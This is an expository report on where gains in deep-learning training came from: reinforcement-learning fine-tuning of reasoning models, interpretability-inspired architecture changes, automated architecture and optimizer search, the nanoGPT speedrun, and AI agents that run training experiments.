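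Neither leaked questions nor Qwen's habits can explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of main training and one from slightly later, after training on more carefully chosen data had begun. Both versions then trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version wrote the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7.

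They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Mao and colleagues concluded that random rewards can bring out skills that a model has but does not yet use reliably. A developer who sees a score rise therefore can't assume that the model learned anything from the reward, and needs to compare the score with those from a random reward and a better prompt.

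### Ranking the design choices

Developers had many versions of the method to choose from, but little idea which would work best with more compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out. They fitted each run's results to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute used. A is the ceiling that R approaches, M is the compute at which the model reaches half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model reaches 80% of the possible gain at twice M and 90% at three times M.

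They first changed one part at a time in a model with 8 billion weights, then tested scale.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Newer loss functions in place of a popular variant of GRPO | Much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit numbers in the output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Dropping problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Longer responses or larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
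| Generating answers continuously while training | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Three ways of normalizing advantages | Little difference |

The change to 32-bit numbers helped because developers generate answers and train on them with different software. Rounding makes the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for each token, and the method relies on the ratio of those probabilities. The last row suggests that the difficulty bias found by Liu and colleagues has little effect in practice.

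Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling, though less efficiently. Even the 32-bit output layer made little difference once the other changes were in place, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. As with changes to architecture, the combined gain was not the sum of the gains measured separately.

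In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance on held-out problems over the next 50,000. Those problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so this does not show that performance on other tasks is predictable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such curves predict mathematics scores well up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but are less reliable for coding and planning. It also notes that most runs end long before the ceiling, so a simpler formula, in which scores rise with the logarithm of compute, often fits just as well.

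### The size of the gain

In August 2025, Ho and Berg estimated in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times across the benchmarks and models they studied.

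About half of the gain came from the training and half from thinking for longer when answering. If the two effects multiply, each contributed a factor of about three. This split assumes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added. Thinking for longer used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, which users pay for with every question. Gains were large in mathematics but almost zero on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

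Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and 10 times only "every once in a while". Ho and Berg thought reasoning training might have been a bigger advance than the transformer. The comparison depends on scale, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was several hundredfold for models of the size used in 2023.

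Later estimates combine reasoning with other progress. Ho's 2026 guess of tenfold a year includes all training after pretraining. MIRI's higher estimate includes reasoning models, and readers disagreed about whether it should, because longer reasoning replaces some training compute with compute during use. The 2025 figure also describes an early stage of the method. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

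### Theory, trial and explanation

The mathematics for making rewarded outputs more likely dates from the early 1990s, so developers did not find the basic update rule by trial and error. DeepSeek took more of a risk when it trained a model without worked solutions to test its suspicion that human examples would limit what the model tried.

Developers found most later improvements by watching runs and comparing results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents the variants of GRPO as repairs for particular faults. For example, it recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve. Liu and colleagues had found that fault by reading the GRPO formula. Khatri and colleagues relied on hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours of experiments to develop ScaleRL, a training recipe that contained no new methods, and still described the field as "more art than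 science".

Research into how this training changes a model came after the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), published about a year after DeepSeek's recipe, examines models' internals to explain how the training activates memorized shortcuts. Developers needed to know only that a base model sometimes solves the problems, since otherwise it would never earn a reward for a correct answer. Liu and colleagues checked this for six base models by sampling eight answers to each question and counting the questions with at least one right answer.

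## Gains that came from studying what trained networks had learned

In some cases, researchers examined a trained network and used what they saw to design a better one. The oldest well-known example comes from image recognition.

### The first layers of AlexNet

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, had first-layer filters that were 11 pixels wide and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

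Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed a way to see which pattern in an image had caused a given activation:

1. Run the network on an image. Wherever it keeps only the largest number in a small region, record that number's position.
2. Set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one of interest.
3. Work back toward the image. At each layer, return the numbers to their recorded positions, replace negative ones with zero, and apply the layer's filters in reverse.

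In Zeiler and Fergus's own network, the second layer responded to corners and edges, the fourth to things like dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects. In AlexNet, the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the second layer showed false patterns because the first layer's stride was too large. Zeiler and Fergus cut the width of the first-layer filters to 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The share of images whose correct label was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

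Some of that gain may have come from the denser connections in the new network's middle layers. Enlarging those layers, which required no visualization, lowered the error further to 16.0%. The visualizations mainly saved time. One training run took about 12 days on a single GPU, so testing five filter widths with three strides each would have taken six months. A group with more GPUs could have found the same filter width and stride by comparing errors.

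Competitors beat the result within a year, but the residual networks of 2015 also started with 7-pixel filters and a stride of 2. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes work before Zeiler and Fergus as "hit-and-trial", though trial and error remained common long afterward.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit that lets a transformer continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the model has to predict the next word. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

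1. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the later head searches for a position that follows an earlier "cat". It finds "sat".
3. The later head, called an induction head, copies "sat" forward and raises its logit.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even in random text. It needs two layers because, in an ordinary one-layer transformer, the key at "sat" contains nothing about "cat".

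Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and more than 75% of the models' final ability to use earlier text to predict later text appeared in the same period. Removing these heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all of that ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

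To test the explanation, they changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. In this "smeared key" design, the key at position j becomes

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. If s is 0.1, the key at "sat" is 90% the key for "cat", so a single head can find it. One-layer models did then learn to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. An automated search at Google, called Primer, had found a related change in 2021, small convolutions that mix neighboring positions, without any knowledge of induction heads.

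*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved for a simplified model that the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the context length.

### Recall tests for new architectures

Induction heads had more influence on state-space models, which read text into a memory of fixed size. These models need less compute than attention on long texts, but in 2022 they were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks to investigate why. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that such tasks account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from context. In the induction task, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and must answer "2".

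Existing state-space models did poorly on these tasks, which suggested they had trouble remembering what followed an event and comparing distant tokens. Fu and colleagues built a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 holds the most recent tokens, and another stores information for the rest of the text. When 2 comes right after "a", a multiplication saves 2 in the second part. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves it.

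The table compares two-layer models on the tasks, and larger models with about 125 million weights on web text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

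H3 closed most of the gap with transformers. The two tasks only imperfectly predicted performance on web text, where Gated State Spaces did better than S4D despite doing worse on both tasks. Adding two attention layers to each model removed most of H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces. H3 then reached a perplexity of 19.6 and Gated State Spaces 19.8, both better than the transformer.

H3 never became a leading design, but Mamba, a widely used state-space model from 2023, simplified H3's layer and also used an induction task as a test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine layers from Mamba's second version with attention. *Zoology* (2023) also studied recall in efficient language models. The recall tasks are outcome tests, and associative recall is older than the research on induction heads. Researchers could have used these tasks without studying a transformer's internals, but the circuit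 gave them a reason to think the tasks mattered.

### Attention sinks

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store fills up in a long conversation. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that dropping the oldest entries to make room ruins the model's predictions. The perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book was 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

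In MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Guangxuan Xiao reports that plots of attention in Llama 2 showed later tokens giving much of their attention to the first few tokens across most layers, whatever those first tokens were. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao named these early tokens attention sinks.

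A head's attention shares have to add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and three other tokens a score of 0. The first token gets 98% of the attention and the others get 0.7% each. If the software deletes the first token, each of the others jumps to 33%, and the head adds a lot of irrelevant information to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges* (2024) supports this account, reporting that models with up to 1 billion weights developed no sinks when their attention shares did not have to add up to one.

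Keeping the first four tokens in the cache let existing models process 4 million tokens with steady perplexity, up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the recent window for each new token. The models still could not use text that had been dropped from the cache. Intel, Hugging Face and Nvidia added the method to their software within months. An engineer might have found this fix without plotting attention, because perplexity rose sharply as soon as the first token was dropped.

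### Learned sinks

Xiao and colleagues also trained a model of 160 million weights with a special token at the start of every text. The model needed only that token as an attention sink, but its benchmark scores were about the same as those of a model trained without the token.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which each head learns a number b that takes up attention without belonging to any token:

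share of token i = e^(sᵢ)/(e^b + sum of e^(sⱼ) over all tokens)

Here s is a token's attention score. With b = 5 and three scores of 0, each token gets 0.7% of the attention, and the rest goes to no token. OpenAI cites attention sinks and an earlier proposal to add 1 to the denominator. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash, another open model, uses the same term.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that heads in gpt-oss-20b do use the learned sink, which took 34% of the attention in layers that can see the whole text. It is less clear that the sink makes a model better. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a similar term and left it out, because it gave no clear or consistent improvement and several heads continued to use the first token as a sink.

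### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, reported a larger gain from multiplying each attention head's output by a gate:

gated output = output × sigmoid(xW)

Here x is the current token's vector and W is a learned table of weights. Since a sigmoid can be close to 0, the gate can remove nearly all of a head's output when that output isn't useful. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned sink is also a kind of gate. In the example above, the sink multiplies all the ordinary attention shares by 0.02.

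Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants. These are some of their results for mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Version | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Output gate that ignores the current token | 5.917 | 36.4% |
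| Output gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

The best gate also raised the MMLU score by 2 points and added less than 2% to the running time. Adding 400 million weights as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964. Removing the sink accounts for only part of the benefit, because the gate in the last row left the sink almost intact and still achieved nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rest to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between two tables of weights.

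The gain was smaller in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. The gate lowered perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion training tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion. It helped more on texts longer than those used in training. After the researchers extended the models' context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test, and the model without the gate scored 31.7.

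Qiu and colleagues found the best gate by comparing losses and benchmark scores, then analyzed its effect on sinks. They acknowledge that Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort had already used gates in a 2023 paper to help attention heads "do nothing" and so remove extreme values that make compression difficult. The two groups therefore arrived at much the same change by different methods.

In a talk on attention sinks, Xiangming Gu of Google DeepMind says the designs of Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss take sinks into account. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) adopts gates to reduce sinks.

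A sink is not necessarily a defect, though. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that other changes, including one that strengthens the first-token sink, achieve losses comparable to those of gated attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 40.3 for 600-million-weight models trained with learned sinks and 40.4 for those trained with gates.

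### Registers in image models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that a few patches, mostly in plain background, had unusually long vectors. The paper concluded that the network had reused these patches for internal calculations, which spoiled the local information they should have held.

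They added extra tokens called registers to give the network somewhere else to do this work. The artifacts disappeared, and the models set a record for self-supervised models (those trained without labels) on tasks that need a prediction for each part of an image. According to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), four registers add less than 2% to the computation. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer, includes four by default.

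Researchers had earlier added similar memory tokens to language transformers, so the idea did not depend on seeing the artifacts. Tests of whole-image classification might have missed much of the benefit, since *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reports only that registers maintain or improve accuracy on that task. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) examined the network's internals more closely. It moved the large activations into an added token after training and found that a single register can reproduce most of the effect of four trained ones.

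### The dispute over interpretability research

H3 worried some people in AI safety because interpretability research meant to make AI safer seemed to have made it more capable. This concern was one reason Lawrence Chan and Marius Hobbhahn wrote the 2023 post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Chan recalls in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. They argued that the answer depends on how much a given piece of work helps safety compared with capabilities. One reader doubted that interpretability was especially likely to increase capabilities, and another observed that improving models seemed easier than understanding the improvements.

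Chan knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but none that had contributed to the strongest models or kept its advantage as models grew. That comment predates gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next. Gated attention now weakens the claim, although the Qwen team found the best version of it by comparing results. Leading companies also keep most of their architectures secret, so outsiders can't check how often interpretability findings have helped them.

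*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, takes the opposite view, that research on attention sinks and extreme values has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". It counts informal, intuitive analysis as interpretability, which would include Xiao's attention plots. If the term covers only detailed accounts of circuits, H3 is the clearest example in this section of a gain from interpretability. Studying induction heads helped Fu and colleagues identify what state-space models lacked, but they designed the new layer using the mathematics of state-space models and linear attention.

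## Exhaustive search and human judgment in choosing changes

Developers settled most of these design choices by comparing results, but a comparison ranks only the versions that somebody chose to try. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants of gated attention, a tiny fraction of the possible changes to a transformer. Good ideas are still needed because there are too many combinations to try them all. People and automated searches have both had to narrow the options first.

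### The cost of trying everything

Suppose a developer can turn each of 30 possible changes on or off. That gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, recipes. In March 2026, the record for training a small GPT-2 to a fixed loss was 1.43 minutes on eight H100 chips. At that speed, trying every recipe once on the same eight chips would take about 2,900 years.

One run of each recipe would not be enough anyway. Runs that differ only in their random starting numbers end with slightly different losses, and this seed noise can hide a small gain. If σ is the standard deviation of the final loss, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A developer who wants to detect a gain of δ needs δ to be at least z times that amount, where a higher z makes the test stricter. Solving for n gives the number of runs per recipe:

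n ≈ 2(zσ/δ)²

With σ = 0.0013, δ = 0.001 and z = 2, n is 2 × 2.6², or about 14. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. With 14 runs, a real gain of 0.001 would still miss the threshold about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 28 runs.

Large searches also produce false positives. At a threshold of z = 2, about 2.3% of useless changes pass by chance, which would be about 23 million out of a billion.

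Testing the changes one at a time takes much less compute. Running a baseline and each of thirty changes 14 times takes 434 runs, or about ten hours on the same machine. This method assumes that each change has the same effect whatever else is in the recipe, but the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' transformer experiments overlapped heavily. It also misses pairs of changes that help only together.

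### Neural architecture search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to design others:

1. A recurrent network called the controller generates a description of an image network, including the height, width and number of filters in each layer and the connections between layers.
2. The software trains the described network on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data.
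3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller, using the new network's validation accuracy as the reward.
4. The process repeats, with 800 networks training at once on 800 GPUs.

The controller had four options for each of three filter settings in every layer, so a 15-layer network had 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible designs before counting connections. The search trained 12,800 networks. Its results depended heavily on what people fixed in advance or added afterward.

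| Version | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Controller sets filters and connections | 5.50% |
| Controller also sets strides | 6.01% |
| People place two pooling layers, which shrink the image | 4.47% |
| People then add 40 filters to every layer | 3.65% |

The best human designs of a similar kind had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. Giving the controller more freedom made the result slightly worse, because there were more designs to search. People had also supplied the main components of the search space, including convolutions, batch normalization and skip connections. Without its skip connections, the 15-layer design had an error of 7.97%.

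Zoph and Le found that their controller did better than random search at designing a recurrent network for text. Researchers then developed methods that needed less computing, such as ENAS and DARTS, but compared them with very weak versions of random search, some of which tried only one or eight designs. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. They trained random designs briefly, kept the best quarter for longer training, and repeated this, which let them try more than 300 designs. They also tested a version in which all the designs share one set of weights, which avoids training each from scratch. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text.

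| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 |
| ENAS, rerun by the DARTS team | 58.6 |
| DARTS, published result | 55.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights, first run | 55.5 |
| Random search with shared weights, second run | 56.5 |
| Best human design listed | 54.4 |

The two runs of the shared-weight method differed by 1.0, more than the gap between the published ENAS and DARTS results. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 recent architecture search papers and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its search exactly.

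### Searches that started from human designs

Random search did well partly because people had already removed most of the bad options. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used a much less restricted search space, allowing programs made from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, with no ready-made attention layer. Among random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the search started with copies of the transformer. It made random changes to good programs, kept the better results, and tried about 25,000 variants, each for an average of 1.1 hours on one Google TPU chip.

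The winning program also contained changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12. So and colleagues tested the changes separately and found that two accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of ReLU, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −3 still gives 0. The other adds small convolutions to the queries, keys and values. With 500 million weights, Primer matched Google's original T5 architecture using 4.2 times less compute. That version of T5 lacked the gated feed-forward layers that many developers have since adopted.

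Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimizer in a similar way. They tried more than 2 million random programs built from 45 mathematical functions, and the best was much worse than AdamW. They then ran a search that started from AdamW and inserted, deleted or altered one line at a time. This worked better than random search or tuning AdamW's constants, even when those two methods had four times as much compute. The whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days.

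Each trial used a small model that trained in under 20 minutes, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Some programs kept improving on the small models while getting worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore retested the promising programs on larger tasks and then simplified the winner. The raw program included an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, which the final rule leaves out. They called the result Lion:

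c = 0.9 × (old m) + 0.1 × g

new weight = old weight − η × (sign(c) + λ × old weight)

new m = 0.99 × (old m) + 0.01 × g

Here g is the slope, m is its running average, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, so, apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it does not store an average of squared slopes.

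Lion cut the pretraining compute for some image models by a factor of up to five, but on some large language tasks its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues later ran a carefully tuned comparison and found only modest speedups over AdamW for any optimizer. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates, although its training runs lasted only 500 steps.

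### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Lion is short enough for a person to read. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) instead searched for a reinforcement learning rule in the form of a neural network. Its agents are networks that play video games. They choose moves and also produce predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, uses these predictions and the game's rewards to define the agents' training loss.

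The meta-network starts with random weights, so its rule is useless at first. Many agents train with it in parallel, each in its own game. The software estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved the agents' performance, and makes that change. Oh and colleagues developed one rule on 57 Atari games and found that it also worked in games the search had not used. Later rules did better as the team added more varied games to the search. Across several benchmarks, the learned rules matched or outperformed leading human-designed ones.

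People still chose the games, the goal of maximizing reward, and the format in which the meta-network could express a rule. The search could not find a learning method outside this format, but it improved the rule without anyone knowing what the meta-network's weights represented. Oh and colleagues studied the predictions afterward and found that some anticipated large rewards.

The search takes a lot of compute because each evaluation involves training agents. In the original work, an agent trained for 20 to 200 million steps before the software replaced it. *GREMLIN* (2026) followed the same procedure with much smaller agents and lifetimes of up to a million steps, and still used about 616 GPU-hours.

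### Published changes that did not carry over

People who choose changes by judgment also pick many that don't work elsewhere. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. Tuning every variant separately for each task took 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time. No variant was significantly better than the standard design. The best value for a setting such as the learning rate hardly depended on the other settings, so a developer could tune them one at a time.

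In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, researchers rebuilt more than 40 transformer changes in one codebase and tested them in models with about 223 million weights. Most did not help meaningfully. Those that did were usually small changes to activation functions or normalization, changes that added weights or slowed the model down, or ideas that came from the same codebase. The success of the last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the software. To check for mistakes, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the rebuilt versions. Six replied, and all approved the code.

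The study used the same hyperparameters for nearly every design, which may have hurt the performance of some. Greff and colleagues had avoided this problem with LSTMs and still found no improvement, so poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens each and averaged each model's accuracy over 12 benchmarks. Across three baseline runs with different seeds, this average had a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. Six changes raised the average by more than two standard deviations, six lowered it by more than two, and seven fell in between. By the formula above, confirming a gain of 0.2 points would take about nine runs of each version, but most versions had only one.

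With 19 tests, one or two results are likely to pass by chance, so Zhao and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Only two gains met it. One came from HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization layers, but at 3 billion weights it made training fail with all three seeds. The other came from Softpick, which sets small attention shares to zero and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. The Softpick result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated a noise estimate from three runs as exact. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053, which does not meet the stricter threshold.

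Primer's squared ReLU gained 0.5 points, which did not pass the stricter threshold either. Gated attention combined with query-key normalization gained 0.3 points, less than query-key normalization alone. This does not refute the results of Qiu and colleagues, who trained much larger models on far more text.

The tests also showed that loss can be a poor predictor of accuracy. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. A search that kept changes that cut running time and barely affected loss might have accepted this one.

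### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The starting program took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had cut the time to about 3 minutes by January 2025. The record stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds within three months. By March 2026, after 77 records by 36 contributors, it was about 1 minute and 26 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

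In April 2026, a researcher used Claude Code to classify the records by the depth and origin of their ideas. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave about a 21-fold speedup, leaving only about 1.5-fold for deeper ones. Shallow changes included installing a newer version of PyTorch and lowering a limit on the output logits from 30 to 15.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
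| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7-fold | FlashAttention-3 |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0-fold | Skip connections arranged as in an older image network |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6-fold | Muon |

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records came from inventions. If Muon contributed its reported 1.35-fold gain, all the other inventions together contributed only about a 1.2-fold gain.

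"Shallow" describes only the contestant's own step. One contestant gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature that took sophisticated engineering to build. The large share from imported ideas shows that contestants could gain a lot by knowing the literature, but other researchers had already invented and tested those ideas.

The record also omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often a contestant's ideas worked. The models are also tiny, and Gundlach reports that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, did not expect some of the tricks to work at larger scale. The gains looked similar, though slightly smaller, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Gundlach also estimates that the contest's savings in FLOPs correspond to an efficiency gain of 1.61 times a year when spread over the seven years since GPT-2. Contestants moved much faster than that because they began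 by catching up on years of published work.

### Research taste and cheap experiments

People chose the starting design, the building blocks and the test for the machine searches. They used research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. They relied mostly on what had worked before, not on knowledge of how trained models work internally.

Even modest judgment about which changes to test can save a lot of compute. Suppose one in 1,000 possible changes lowers the loss by 0.001, compared with one in 20 of the changes a good researcher picks. The researcher then needs only a fiftieth as many tests to find each good change. A change that passes is also more likely to be good. If someone tests 1,000 unselected changes with 14 runs each, about 23 useless ones pass, and the one good change has an even chance of passing. If the researcher picks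 the 1,000 changes, about 25 good ones pass along with 22 useless ones.

This argument is weaker when experiments take little compute. Retesting the 23 false winners with new seeds would eliminate nearly all of them and take little extra compute. Researchers' judgment is also unreliable, as the failed transformer changes and Penedo and colleagues' wrong guess about removing duplicates show. The speedrun suggests that many modest ideas can add up to a large gain, and in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents beat the human baseline on a related contest with about 10,000 runs.

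However, experiments take little machine time only when the models are small. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a run with 3 billion weights took about nine times as much machine time as one with 1.2 billion, and the largest models take far more. All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size still helped, but their ranking changed so much that the smaller runs could not be used to predict which would help most. A developer who can do only one large run has to choose among such changes some other way.

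## What automated researchers have done with training recipes

Since early 2026, several teams have had AI agents do the whole job of choosing and testing changes to training recipes. These agents are language models that write and run code with little supervision. An earlier system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, had language models rewrite programs and kept the versions that scored best. Google used it to speed up part of the code that trains Gemini, whereas the newer agents edit the training recipe itself.

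### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, who had cut the cost of matching GPT-2 with nanochat, released autoresearch in March 2026. It consists of a short program that trains a small language model on one GPU, plus written instructions for an agent. As *karpathy/autoresearch* describes it, the agent repeats a simple loop:

1. Edit the training file, which contains the architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters.
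2. Train the new version for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure its validation loss in bits per byte.
4. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The agent can't change the data loading or the test, or install new software. According to Garry's List, the agent saves its work to a version history as it finds better settings. The person in charge writes instructions in plain text and leaves the experiments to the agent.

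Bits per byte make models with different vocabularies comparable. A model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. The conversion is

bits per byte = loss per token/(0.693 × bytes per token)

A loss of 3.0 with tokens that average 4.5 bytes gives 0.96 bits per byte. Because the time limit is fixed, speed also matters, and an optimizer that reduces the loss more per step can still do worse if its steps are slow. However, a five-minute limit favors changes that help early in training, and the best recipe may differ on another chip.

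*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) added an outer loop in which the same language model reads the search procedure's code, looks for bottlenecks and writes new search methods. This lowered the loss on Karpathy's benchmark by 0.045, about five times the improvement from the ordinary loop. The paper's analysis suggests that the new methods helped by stopping the agent from repeating the same kinds of edit, which pushed it toward changes it would normally have avoided.

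*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) tested whether a model can tell which code edits will work before running them. The test used 296 pairs of edits to the same code, where one edit had improved the result and the other had not. When the model's repeated judgments agreed, it picked the better edit 79.5% of the time, but it was much less reliable late in a search. Ji and Ding therefore had agents propose several ideas at a time, compare them using a record of similar past attempts, and run only the most promising. In tests totaling 4,000 training runs, this gave better final results for the same number of runs on a small language model, image classification and forecasting.

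### Agents in the speedrun

Researchers can use the nanoGPT speedrun to compare agents with people. In each of the 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), an agent gets the code for one record and tries to reproduce the next. The best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints, some of which read like a paper on the new method.

Soon afterward, AI systems helped set new records, although the gains were small. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, a 1.6% improvement, by removing unnecessary memory traffic and repeated calculations from the GPU programs. Two earlier systems, Hiverge and Locus, had contributed improvements of 1.3% and 0.9%. The official record also credits a person in each case.

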